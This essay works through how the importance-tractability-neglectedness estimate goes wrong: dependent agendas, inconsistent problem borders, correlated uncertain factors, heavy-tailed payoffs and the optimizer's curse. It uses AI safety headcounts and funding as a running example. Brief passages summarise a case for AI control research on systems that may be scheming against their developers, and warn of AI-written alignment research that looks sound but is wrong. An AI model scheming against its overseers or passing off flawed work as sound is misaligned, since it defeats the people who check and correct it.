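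An agenda can have more than one of these roles. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act on goals of its own. They present it as a safer path than building AI agents, which makes it a rival to research on aligning agents. They also suggest using it as a guardrail on other people's agents and as a tool for safety research. Its value as a rival is highest if alignment of agents fails, but its value as a research tool may be higher if other alignment agendas are doing well enough to use its results.

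Other agendas are valuable mainly because they help other research succeed. Shah and colleagues expect interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, to make both lines of defence more effective. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment needed a benchmark to optimise, so better benchmarks make cheaper agents more valuable, and vice versa. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warned the same year that agents' work could contain errors that nobody notices. If it does, research on how to check that work becomes more valuable as agents produce more of it.

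Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, objects to control research because of this kind of dependence. Control research aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be scheming against their developers. Wentworth thinks disaster is more likely to come from early systems producing alignment research that looks good but is wrong, which people then rely on to build more powerful systems. In the first example's terms, control is agenda A, sound AI-written alignment research is agenda B, and a good outcome requires both. If B has a 10% chance of success, control has only a tenth of the importance it seems to have. The objection is weaker to the extent that control has benefits that don't depend on B, such as preventing harm from the early systems themselves. Those benefits belong in s_A.

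### Comparing distant causes

A defender of the three-factor estimate can reply that it was meant for comparing very different causes, such as malaria and fusion power, whose values depend too little on each other to matter. This is mostly right, because a malaria vaccine is worth about the same whether or not fusion works, so c is close to zero.

Even distant causes can affect each other's value, but the effect is usually small. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a global catastrophe will prevent people from benefiting from a cure. Halving that chance raises the cure's expected value by 12.5%, or about a tenth of a point on the 80,000 Hours scale. That is far too little to overturn the four-point gap the organisation looks for.

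The reply doesn't help someone choosing between agendas within a field, where one agenda often builds on the results of another. It also fails when an agenda depends on another that is unlikely to succeed. If a gene therapy is useless without a delivery method that has a 1% chance of working, counting the therapy's full benefits overstates its importance a hundredfold, which is equal to that entire four-point gap.

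An evaluator can check whether dependence matters by estimating an agenda's importance twice, once assuming the other agenda succeeds and once assuming it fails. For malaria and fusion, the two estimates will be nearly the same. If the estimates for another pair of agendas differ by a factor of ten or more, the evaluator needs to estimate the other agenda's chance of success before ranking either one.

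## Where the borders of a problem are drawn

Estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness all depend on what the evaluator counts as part of the problem. An evaluator who scores two agendas separately, for example, has already drawn a border between them. The product of the three estimates is right only if all three use the same border.

80,000 Hours acknowledges that defining a problem differently can make it look more or less pressing. For example, malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it. Both scores can be right, since one describes a dollar spent on malaria and the other a dollar spread across many diseases. But comparing malaria with the whole of education would be misleading, because some part of education may be equally promising.

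### Broad benefits and narrow effort

According to 80,000 Hours, ageing plays some part in almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, yet only a few institutes study its causes. Combining these two facts into one very high score could be misleading, because the ill health is counted much more broadly than the research. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| What the evaluator counts | Importance | Share solved by doubling funding | Annual funding | Good done per extra $1 million |
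|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research that bears on ageing | 1,000 | 10% | $10 billion | 0.01 |
| Research on the causes of ageing, and only the ill health it could prevent | 50 | 10% | $100 million | 0.05 |
| All ill health from ageing, but only funding for research on its causes | 1,000 | 10% | $100 million | 1 |

The mixed estimate in the last row is 20 times too high for research on the causes of ageing. To keep the importance at 1,000, an evaluator would have to lower tractability to 0.5%, because solving a tenth of a part worth 50 solves only 0.5% of a whole worth 1,000.

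The same mistake is easy to make with a cause such as improving how institutions make decisions. An estimate may count every better decision a government might make as part of the cause's importance, but count as effort only the few people who describe their work in those words, leaving out auditors, civil service reformers and many others. It is safer to start with the work that the effort figure covers and ask what that work could achieve.

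Even when the borders are drawn consistently, evaluators can miss some of the work inside them. They tend to know about work in their own circle and in the current year, and may not know that someone tried the same approach a decade ago. Partial figures also distort comparisons. Suppose the United States spends $10 million a year on each of two fields. If that is half of the world's spending on one and a twentieth on the other, the totals are $20 million and $200 million, and the fields differ tenfold in neglectedness.

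### Approaches that can solve only part of a problem

Some approaches would leave much of a problem unsolved at any level of funding. If a third of the deaths from a disease occur among people who never reach a clinic, a drug that only clinics can give will not prevent those deaths. If there is also only a 30% chance that any such drug can work, unlimited research funding would prevent an expected 20% of all deaths from the disease.

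An evaluator can set importance at that 20% and define tractability as the share of it that doubling the resources would achieve. Or they can count all the deaths in importance and make tractability five times lower. Making both adjustments would penalise the approach twice, and making neither would overrate it fivefold.

### The expansion trick

The error can be much larger when evaluators rely on a rule of thumb for tractability. Kwa argued that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability, but applying that rule to a problem with broad enough borders can inflate its score.

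Suppose ten health workers serve a town where 100 people still need a vaccine, and doubling the staff would reach ten of them. The estimate for one more worker is 100 × 10% × 1/10, or one person vaccinated. Now redefine the problem to include another 100,000 people in a war zone whom nobody can reach. Importance rises about 1,000 times. The number of workers stays at ten, because nobody works in the war zone. An evaluator who believes that tractability varies at most a hundredfold cuts it from 10% to 0.1%, and the estimate becomes

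100,100 × 0.1% × 1/10 ≈ 10 people vaccinated

The extra worker would do the same job in the same town but now looks ten times more valuable. The true tractability of the enlarged problem is ten people out of 100,100, or about 0.01%, and using that figure brings the estimate back to one.

The rule fails here because its lower limit is based on the judgement that a thousand times the resources would bring real progress on any problem that is solvable in theory. In this example, they would bring real progress in the town but not in the war zone.

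This can happen unintentionally, because a field's natural description of success may include vast goals that no one knows how to pursue. For example, an estimate of the importance of research on governing outer space might include the value of using many galaxies well, though people today may be able to influence almost none of that. Even a tiny chance of influencing so much may be worth a great deal, but the tractability figure has to reflect how tiny the chance is, and the hundredfold rule would replace it with a much larger one.

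A broader border is sometimes justified. A method that helps with five sub-problems may look mediocre in each sub-problem's estimate. The evaluator can treat work on the method as its own field, counting only the people who work on it and its combined benefits across the five sub-problems.

Very narrow borders also distort the estimates. If a problem is defined as the poverty of one person who receives no aid, its neglectedness is infinite, although helping that person may be no more cost-effective than helping anyone else equally poor. 80,000 Hours avoids infinite scores by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This is sensible for a research field, but if $1,000 would lift that person out of poverty, the assumption makes helping them look 1,000 times worse than it is.

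### Counting crowding twice

In everyday speech, a tractable problem is one where a little more work would achieve a lot. This depends partly on how crowded the problem is, because extra work usually achieves more where few people have worked before. An evaluator who rates tractability in this sense and then multiplies by neglectedness counts crowding twice.

Suppose two fields are equally important and doubling the resources would solve 10% of either problem, but one has received $10 million and the other $100 million. Under logarithmic returns, another $1 million would solve about 1.4% of the first problem and 0.14% of the second, so it would do about ten times as much good in the less-funded field. An evaluator who enters those two percentages as tractability and then divides by funding would get a ratio of 100 instead, an overestimate of two points on the 80,000 Hours scale.

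*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* prevents this by defining tractability in terms of a doubling of resources, which takes more in a larger field. But the definition helps only if people use it when they estimate tractability. Experts asked "how tractable is this?" may well be thinking about the next grant rather than a doubling.

Another remedy is to rank problems by importance divided by resources, then ask whether anything unrelated to crowding, such as political opposition or a need for many countries to act together, could reverse the ranking. But the evaluator then has to imagine how each problem would look at the same level of funding. If someone can directly estimate how much of a problem another $1 million would solve, multiplying that by the problem's importance gives the marginal value, and neglectedness isn't needed.

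### Can solvability correct for indirect effort?

80,000 Hours leaves accidental, or indirect, effort out of neglectedness and relies on a lower solvability score to make up for it. To test this defence, let D be direct spending, I indirect spending, and w the usefulness of an indirect dollar compared with a direct one. If returns to the combined effort are logarithmic, progress is a·ln(D + wI), and

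value of the next direct dollar = a / (D + wI) = [a·D / (D + wI)] × 1/D

The bracketed term is the corrected solvability and 1/D is neglectedness, so the defence holds algebraically. It requires multiplying solvability by D/(D + wI), the direct share of all useful effort.

That share is hard to estimate. Suppose a field has $100 million of direct spending and $10 billion of indirect spending. If an indirect dollar is a tenth as useful as a direct one (w = 10%), the total is equivalent to $1.1 billion of direct spending, and solvability should be 11 times lower. If the evaluator knows only that w is between 1% and 100%, the right correction could be anywhere from 2 to 101 times. 80,000 Hours leaves indirect effort out of neglectedness because it is hard to measure and even harder to weight, but correcting solvability requires the same measurement and weighting.

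The correction also undermines the hundredfold range. If a problem receives $1 million of direct spending and indirect work worth $10 billion of direct spending, a thousandfold increase in direct spending would raise the useful total by only 10%. If doubling the useful total would solve 10% of the problem, that increase would solve about 1.4%. An evaluator who gave the direct effort an ordinary solvability score of 10% per doubling would overrate it by a factor of about 10,000.

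80,000 Hours also allows evaluators to include indirect effort in neglectedness, weighted by its usefulness. This seems better because, although it requires the same guesses, readers can see them, and tractability can then measure how hard the problem is.

### Projects inside a field

Donors and researchers rarely support a whole field. They fund or join particular projects, which can differ greatly within a field. Suppose a field has ten projects, of which one does 50 units of good per dollar and the other nine do 1. Money spread evenly across that field does 5.9 units per dollar, while every project in a second field does 10. A donor should choose the second field unless they can recognise the best project in the first, which does five times as much good per dollar as any project in the second.

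Tractability is also hard to estimate without imagining particular projects, since the evaluator has to picture what the extra money would pay for. A claim that poverty is a more pressing problem than climate change therefore tends to mean that the best known ways of reducing poverty do more good than the best known ways of limiting climate change. Evaluators can rule out a whole field without looking at its projects only if they know something that applies to all of them, such as that none could work, that others will solve the problem anyway, or that the problem is too small to matter.

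*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes measuring the neglectedness of solutions. Funders spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction of that amount on preparing for its effects, such as by researching food that can grow without sunlight in a nuclear winter.

The same essay's other example presents protecting rainforests as a neglected response to climate change, but a commenter pointed out that natural solutions are among the best-funded areas of climate philanthropy. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, described a start-up that uses an unusual kind of molecule to detect other molecules. It has almost no competitors among makers of sensors based on that molecule, but a great many among companies that sell laboratory tests. The second comparison is more informative because customers want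 the test result. A neglected method in a crowded field may likewise be neglected because other methods already do the same job.

A new method in an old field needs its own border. An evaluator who counted all past work on the problem would overlook the easy gains that the method has opened up, but one who ignored past work would credit the method with gains that others have already made. When fracking was new, for instance, an evaluator could have counted only the oil and gas that earlier drilling couldn't reach.

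People disagree about how much projects vary within a field compared with how much fields vary. One commenter estimated that giving cash to very poor people does about 100 times as much direct good as the same money consumed in a rich country, and that bed nets do more than 1,000 times as much. On those rough figures, choosing whom to help accounts for a factor of 100 and choosing how to help them for a factor of about ten. Another commenter cited a hundredfold difference among health programmes in poor countries.

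How broadly to define a problem also depends on the decision. A donor choosing this year's grants can compare single projects, and may estimate their cost-effectiveness directly instead of using the three factors. A student planning for the next 20 years needs to compare broad fields, because the best projects will have changed by then, and skills and contacts carry over more reliably within a broad field.

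### How large is AI safety research?

People often contrast the billions spent on developing AI with the small number of people working to make it safe. That number depends heavily on what counts as safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its figure for each organisation is an intuitive guess based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research.

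*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts research on security and on making models robust to attack, but only by teams that work on safety full-time. It lists about 110 people at large AI companies: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Its author accepts that many other employees may work on safety part-time. One commenter noticed that revisions had repeatedly raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current number of technical researchers might be 50% to 100% too low. Other figures may be too high. A commenter on another copy of the analysis, who works at an institute listed with 25 staff, thought that perhaps a quarter of the institute's work was relevant to the risks from very advanced AI.

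Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that the people focused on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". The column's rough count was 373 people at four companies, or 3.4% of about 11,000 employees. 80,000 Hours, cited by the online reference *Safety Research & Resources*, uses a still wider definition and estimates that several thousand people work on major risks from AI, including researchers at large companies and universities.

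No published count covers everyone at these four companies who works on reliability and security. Their total number of employees is an upper limit. The table shows how much the three-factor estimate changes from its value at 1,100 people if importance and tractability stay the same.

| Who counts | People | Estimate compared with 1,100 people | Change on the 80,000 Hours scale |
|---|---|---|---|
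| Technical researchers only | 600 | 1.8 times | +0.5 |
| Everyone in the 2025 analysis | 1,100 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with Olson's figure for the companies | 1,360 | 0.8 times | −0.2 |
| "Several thousand", taken as 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.28 times | −1.1 |
| The analysis plus every employee of the four companies | 12,000 | 0.09 times | −2.1 |

Even the unrealistically wide count in the last row moves the score by only about two points, half the four-point difference that 80,000 Hours wants before it trusts a ranking. A realistic count of reliability and security staff would move it much less. So the choice of borders can decide a close comparison, but it can't by itself remove a very large lead.

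The right count depends on what importance includes. If it includes the harm done by unreliable products and ordinary cyberattacks, the people who prevent that harm belong in the count. If it includes only catastrophes from AI systems that escape human control, their work should count in proportion to how much it helps prevent those catastrophes. For illustration, giving the extra 2,900 people in the 4,000 figure a weight of a quarter brings the total to about 1,800 and lowers the score by 0.4 points. An evaluator who already considered the companies' work when judging what 1,100 more people would achieve shouldn't lower the score at all.

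Counting money instead of people changes the score more. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an open grantmaking platform, lists grants totalling about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026, with some overlap between funders. On the 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness, spending of $566 million scores 4.5, while 1,100 people score 5.9. 80,000 Hours advises using the lower score. The scores differ because the scale assumes $100,000 per worker, whereas this field received more than $500,000 per worker in grants alone. The bulletin leaves out most government spending and what AI companies spend on their own safety research.

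Part of the apparent tripling between 2025 and 2026 comes from counting a broader range of work. The largest item for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which covers all catastrophic risks, including those unrelated to AI. The bulletin's 2025 figure for the same funder covers only two of its funds. Replacing the $1 billion with this year's grants from those two funds, plus three large AI grants missing from the funder's public database, brings the total to about $1.4 billion. That total still includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers defences against biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

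Borders matter most for small agendas inside the field. The 2025 analysis assigns each organisation to a single category, which puts about 120 people in interpretability and 11 in AI control. Taken literally, these counts make control 11 times more neglected than interpretability, a lead of 2.1 points. But the analysis puts all the technical staff at Google DeepMind in a miscellaneous category, even though the company's safety plan includes monitoring models that may have the wrong goals, which is control work. Moving 20 people from other categories to control would nearly triple its headcount and lower its score by 0.9 points. A difference of 20 people would hardly change the score of the field as a whole.

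## Multiplying best guesses when the factors are uncertain and related

An evaluator can define a problem consistently and still know the three factors only roughly. Multiplying the factors' averages gives the correct expected value if only one factor is uncertain. If two or more are uncertain, this works only when they are unrelated, and in research they are often related.

### Two puzzles in a box

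Moorhouse gives an extreme example in which a coin flip decides which of two puzzles is hidden in a box. The hard puzzle pays $1,000, and a contestant who spends an hour on it has a 0.1% chance of solving it. The easy puzzle pays $1, and the chance of solving it is 99%.

| | Prize | Chance of solving it | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzle | $1,000 | 0.1% | $1.00 |
| Easy puzzle | $1 | 99% | $0.99 |
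| Average | $500.50 | about 50% | just under $1 |

Multiplying the average prize by the average chance gives about $248, which is 250 times too high. On the 80,000 Hours scale, that is an error of nearly five points. The contestant should multiply the prize by the chance within each case, then average the results.

The general rule for two uncertain quantities is

mean of X·Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y

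The covariance is positive if high values of X tend to come with high values of Y, and negative if high values of one tend to come with low values of the other. In this example it is about −$247. If the $1,000 puzzle were the easy one, the covariance would be positive, and the product of the averages would be half the true figure of $495.

Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Their covariance is then zero, but it can also be zero when they are closely related. *Monte Carlo Simulation Techniques* (2020) gives the example of x and x⁴, where x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The value of x completely determines x⁴, but multiplying their averages still gives the correct average for their product.

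Multiplying the averages of three factors is safe if all three are jointly independent, but it isn't enough for every pair to be independent. Suppose importance and tractability are each 0 or 2, depending on separate coin flips, and neglectedness is 2 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each factor averages 1 and no factor predicts any other, but the product averages 2, because it is 8 a quarter of the time, when all three factors are 2, and 0 otherwise.

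### Why the factors are related

Importance and tractability may depend on the same unknown fact. For example, nobody knows how powerful AI systems will become, and more powerful systems could do more harm and be harder to control. Suppose an evaluator thinks two cases are equally likely. In one, solving the problem is worth 10 and doubling the effort would solve 20% of it. In the other, solving it is worth 1,000, but doubling the effort would solve only 1%. Doubling the effort is worth 2 in the first case and 10 in the second, for an average of 6. Multiplying the average importance of 505 by the average tractability of 10.5% gives 53, about nine times the correct value.

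It isn't always clear whether importance and tractability rise together or move in opposite directions. Research on wild animal suffering is more important if insects can suffer. There would then be far more animals to help, so a given project might solve a smaller share of the problem. But if cheap methods turned out to work better for insects than for larger animals, importance and tractability would rise together.

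Fields also stay small because they are hard, which links neglectedness to tractability across fields. But if the evaluator knows that a particular field has 10 researchers, its neglectedness is a fixed number and does not covary with the other factors. The small headcount is a reason to start from a lower average tractability, and after that ordinary multiplication works. Covariance matters again when neglectedness depends on future spending, as it does for a problem with a deadline, because important and tractable problems are likely to attract more money.

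Evidence is mixed on whether the most important research is usually the hardest. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a summary by the AI security company Irregular of a paper written with the research organisation RAND, reports that many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. These tend to need government action or deep technical research, whereas the most cost-effective priorities are shared tools and procedures that the field lacks.

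A broader survey, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. It asked 53 experts to rate areas of AI reliability and security research from 1 to 5. They rated importance by how strongly they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractability by how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Because the tractability question specifies a fixed sum, no separate neglectedness factor is needed. Across the 76 areas with enough responses, the two average ratings have a correlation of about +0.5, so the areas that experts thought more important generally seemed easier too. Most exceptions were in security. For instance, controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability.

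Some of that correlation may come from the raters, because the same people judged both factors and someone who likes a line of research may rate it generously on everything. The correlation is also across 76 areas, so it doesn't measure how importance and tractability are related within the uncertainty about a single area.

The survey also shows how much the order of multiplying and averaging can matter. O'Brien and colleagues rank areas by "promise", the average importance rating times the average tractability rating. The area experts disagreed about most, building verifiable and robust AI architectures, averaged 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. Its score of 13.06 puts it 45th. But if each of its 12 raters is equally likely to be right, the evaluator should multiply each person's two ratings and then average the products. Given the published variances, that average could be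 from about 10.5 to 15.6, depending on whether the people who rated the area important also rated it tractable. With the other scores unchanged, the area could rank from 61st to 24th. Even the correct average would be only a rough guide, since a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much good as a rating of 2.

### Three factors with wide ranges

For most research problems, the evaluator has a range for each factor rather than two clear cases. It is convenient to assume that each factor is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. Suppose the evaluator is 90% sure that each factor lies within a hundredfold range, such as 1 to 100 with a median of 10. The standard deviation of its natural logarithm, σ, is then ln(100)/3.29, or about 1.4. A few very high values raise each factor's mean to e^(σ²/2), or about 2.7, times its median.

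If every pair of logarithms has the same correlation r, then for the product of the three factors

mean / median = e^(1.5σ²(1 + 2r))

When the factors are independent (r = 0), the mean of the product is about 19 times its median. When r = −0.3, the mean is only about 3 times the median, because a high value of one factor usually comes with lower values of the others. Multiplying the three means gives about 19 times the median regardless of r, which overstates the mean by a factor of nearly 6 when r = −0.3 and understates it by the same factor when r = +0.3.

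The error depends heavily on how wide the ranges are.

| 90% range of each factor | Product of the means, relative to the median | True mean at r = −0.3, relative to the median | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 times |
| Hundredfold | 19 | 3.2 | 5.8 times |
| Thousandfold | 744 | 14 | 53 times |

Dependence between the factors is a minor concern if an evaluator knows each one to within a factor of ten, but it can matter more than anything else in the estimate when the ranges are thousandfold.

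The correlations between factors have to be consistent with one another. If importance and neglectedness each have a correlation of −0.8 with tractability, their correlation with each other must be at least +0.28. *The Creation of Puffin, the Automatic Uncertainty Compiler* (2021), which describes software for tracking uncertainty through calculations, warns about correlations that contradict one another. If all three pairs of factors have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −0.5, so −0.3 is already fairly strong.

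A person's "best guess" may also be a median. Multiplying three medians gives the median of the product, but the mean is 19 times as large if the factors are independent and 3 times as large if r is −0.3. Scoring on a logarithmic scale makes it easy to underestimate the mean in this way. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a solution would add a million healthy life years annually, which scores 8 for scale, and a 10% chance that it would add a billion, which scores 14. The average score is 8.6, but the average number of life years is about 101 million, which scores 12. The evaluator should therefore average the life years before converting them to a score.

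### Averages of ratios

Neglectedness is 1 divided by resources (R), and the average of 1/R is higher than 1 divided by the average of R. If a field's spending is lognormally distributed and uncertain by a factor of 100, the first is about 7 times the second. An evaluator who averages several spending estimates and then divides would undervalue the field about sevenfold, or by 1.7 points, if the other factors were unrelated to spending.

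Often they aren't. In the earlier example of a drug that costs $1 billion, each dollar delivers a billionth of the benefit. Suppose past spending is equally likely to be $100 million or $900 million. Doubling it would deliver 10% of the benefit in the first case and 90% in the second, if every added dollar is counted at the same rate.

The second figure is a projection, since only $100 million of work would remain, but it is the right one for valuing the next dollar. Tractability averages 50% and 1/R averages one per $180 million, so their product is about 2.8 billionths of the benefit per dollar. The true value is one billionth in both cases. Multiplying the separate averages gives too high a value because tractability is high exactly when neglectedness is low.

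Averaging ratios causes a different problem when an evaluator compares two fields directly. *The Other Person's Envelope is Always Greener*, by the economist Nalebuff, describes a puzzle in which Ali gets an envelope with a hidden amount of money. A hidden coin flip then decides whether Baba's envelope gets twice as much or half as much. If Ali has $100, Baba has $200 or $50, which averages $125, so Ali is right to want to swap. But Baba can reason that Ali has either half as much or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times as much, and so wants to swap too. Baba is wrong, because Ali has half as much when Baba has $200 and twice as much when Baba has $50. The two ratios refer to different amounts, so their average can't be converted into dollars.

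The same reasoning can make either of two equal causes look far better than the other. In an example from *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, two options each do 1 or 1,000 units of good per dollar, with equal probability and independently. The ratio of the second to the first is 1,000 a quarter of the time, 1 half the time and 1/1,000 the rest of the time, so it averages about 250, as does the ratio of the first to the second. The correct comparison is the difference in good done per dollar, which averages zero.

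An evaluator can avoid this by estimating each field's average good per dollar in a fixed unit, such as healthy life years, and comparing the two averages. Ratios are also safe if the field in the denominator has a known value. For example, an evaluator can safely say that a project might be 1 or 100 times as good as bed nets if everyone agrees what bed nets achieve.

A fixed unit is hard to find when the uncertainty is moral. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* considers someone who doesn't know whether small brains count as much as large ones. If they might count equally, small animals dominate the calculation because they are so numerous. But the person could also reason that more is at stake if large brains matter much more, which favours large animals. The essay argues that no calculation can resolve this, because the two moral views have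 no common unit of value. One reply is to use the experiences people know directly as the unit, which turns the question into how other animals' experiences compare with ours. Anyone comparing the importance of research that helps people with research that helps animals has to take a position on this before averaging.

### When simulation helps

Simulation is the usual way to multiply first and average afterwards. A computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies the values, repeats this thousands of times and averages the products. If the draws reflect how the factors are related, the average includes the effect of their covariance.

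Simulation works best when the evaluator can model why the factors are related. In the AI example, the program would first draw how powerful the systems become, then draw importance and tractability from ranges suited to that case. With only two or three cases, a small table is enough. Simulation is more useful when many uncertain quantities interact, such as the difficulty of a problem in the box model, the growth of other people's spending and the date of a deadline. It can also show which of these quantities affects the result most.

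Simulation helps much less when the evaluator has invented both the ranges and the correlation. In the lognormal example, the formula gives the answer without simulation, but that answer still changes almost sixfold depending on whether the evaluator assumes a correlation of 0 or −0.3. A chart of 10,000 simulated outcomes can make that assumption look like a finding.

Simulations with wide ranges also need a lot of draws. In the independent lognormal example, half of the mean comes from the highest 0.8% of outcomes. With 1,000 draws, only about eight outcomes would supply half of the average, and its standard error would be about 60% of the mean. It takes 100,000 draws to bring that down to 6%. An evaluator should also ask whether those extreme outcomes are believable, because more draws can't show that.

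A lognormal factor can't be negative either, so the simulation assumes that the research can't do harm. The top-ranked area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues was forecasting which new abilities AI models will gain as they grow, and one respondent worried that this forecasting might also speed up the development of dangerous abilities. If a project has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 30 units of harm, its expected value is 2 units, but an estimate that leaves out the harm would put it at 8.

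*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) recommends assuming independence only when there is a good argument for it, and testing how the conclusion changes under other assumptions. If the evaluator can't defend any particular relation between the factors, they can calculate bounds that hold for every possible relation. These bounds can be wide, and of the eleven sets of assumptions the paper compares, the one that left the relation between groups of inputs unspecified gave the widest on average.

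Suppose the evaluator knows a field's funding, and importance and tractability each have a hundredfold range. If the two always move in opposite directions, the mean of their product equals its median. If they are independent, the mean is 7 times the median, and if they always move together, it is 50 times. Assuming independence could therefore put a field's score off by up to 1.7 points in either direction on the 80,000 Hours scale. When two such fields are compared, their errors could be in opposite directions and add up to 3.4 points, which could reverse a lead of two points but not one of four.

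### Three rough guesses or one

An evaluator who guesses the value of the next million dollars directly still has to average over the same cases, including those in which the problem is both important and hard, and nobody else can see whether the evaluator has done so. If the evaluator gives three factors instead, a critic can check each one and ask whether they all describe the same version of the future.

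Guessing each factor separately also lets some errors cancel. If each of the three guesses is typically wrong by a factor of three in a random direction, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 7, rather than the 27 that results if all three errors point the same way. Enthusiasm for a problem tends to raise all three estimates, so it helps to have a different person estimate each factor, provided they first agree on what the problem is and which cases they are averaging over.

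## Rare large successes and the bias of the highest estimate

A problem may score far above all the others because it is that good, since a few research results are worth vastly more than the rest, or because the evaluator made unusually large errors in its favour. An evaluator who believes every such score will pursue some problems that were only overestimated, but dismissing them all would mean missing the few problems that carry most of the value.

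### How unequal the payoffs are

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, collected data on what patents, new drugs and young technology companies earned for their owners or investors. In every sample, the top tenth earned about half of the total or more.

| Sample | Number of cases | Share of value in the top 10% | Tail exponent |
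|---|---|---|---|
| Patents licensed by six US universities, yearly royalties | 350 to 466 | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents licensed by Harvard | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| US inventions patented in Germany | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Technology companies after stock market listing | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Start-ups, two samples | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
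| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of the early 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The tail exponent, a, describes roughly the most valuable quarter of each sample, where the number of cases worth at least V is proportional to V^(−a). The universities' exponent is about 0.64, so patents worth ten times as much are only 4.4 times as rare, and the patents in each tenfold band of value are worth about 2.3 times as much in total as those in the band below. If this pattern continued without limit, the average would never settle, because larger samples would keep including patents valuable enough to raise it. The same would be true for any exponent of 1 or less, which includes everything in the table except drugs.

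The degree of inequality depends on the sample and the method. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports Pakes's 1986 estimates that the top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in Britain and 47% in Germany. All these figures measure private income, but a discovery can do a great deal of good without earning its owner much.

Successful projects seem to differ enormously in value, which explains more of the inequality than failures do. Scherer and colleagues used older data on 16 companies, whose research projects had a 27% chance of succeeding technically, reaching the market and making an adequate profit. When they simulated projects with varying chances at each stage but the same potential profit, the top tenth earned only 24% of the total. In a three-factor estimate, much of the heavy tail would therefore belong to importance rather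 than tractability.

### What a field's average conceals

The total return from the listed companies depended heavily on a few of them. An investor who set aside $1,000 for each of the 110 companies in 1983 would have had $534,580 by the end of 1995, slightly more than the $501,908 from investing in the NASDAQ index. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, supplied 39% of that total. The other 107 did about a third worse than the index. Scherer and colleagues had overlooked Microsoft when they assembled the sample, and adding it would have raised the total by 24%.

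A research field's record can mislead an evaluator in the same way. Suppose that in many fields, each project costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of doing 900 units of good, and otherwise does 1 unit. Every field has the same expected value, about 10 units per project, but their records will differ. After 100 projects each, about 37% of the fields will have had no large success and will average 1 unit per project. Another 37% will have had one and will average about 10, while the remaining 26% will have had two or more and will average about 19 or higher.

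Even a record with one large success may be a poor guide to what the next dollar will achieve. Research problems stay solved, so if the field had only one great discovery to make and has already made it, the next project is worth 1 unit rather than 10.

Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, usually fits the payoffs best, but estimating that average can still take an unrealistic amount of data. If the top tenth of results hold 88% of the value, as with the German patents, a lognormal average is about 20 times the median, and only one result in nine exceeds it. An evaluator would need about 42,000 results to get a standard error of 10% of the average. If the top tenth held half of the value, about 420 would be enough.

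A smooth returns curve also fails to describe a field's progress when one discovery dwarfs the rest, because a curve fitted to that progress would mostly reflect when the discovery happened. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating such a field like a single problem of unknown difficulty.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Now suppose that the evaluator's estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is as likely to be too high as too low and correct on average. The highest of them will still tend to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect, and the proof is short. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the problem that is truly best. That problem's estimate is correct on average, so

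average of the highest estimate ≥ true value of the best problem ≥ average true value of the chosen problem

The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the problem it describes. If three problems are equally good and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. With ten such problems it is 1.5 too high, and with a hundred, 2.5.

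Real differences between the problems reduce the disappointment, but not as quickly as Smith and Winkler first reported. When the true values of three problems are one standard deviation of error apart, their 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 instead of the original 0.22, and the evaluator picks the best problem 73% of the time. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07.

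Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid on a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made a profit.

Website tests are more directly comparable to research. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) reports eight large replications of design changes that had reputedly increased sales or clicks. All eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were statistically significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

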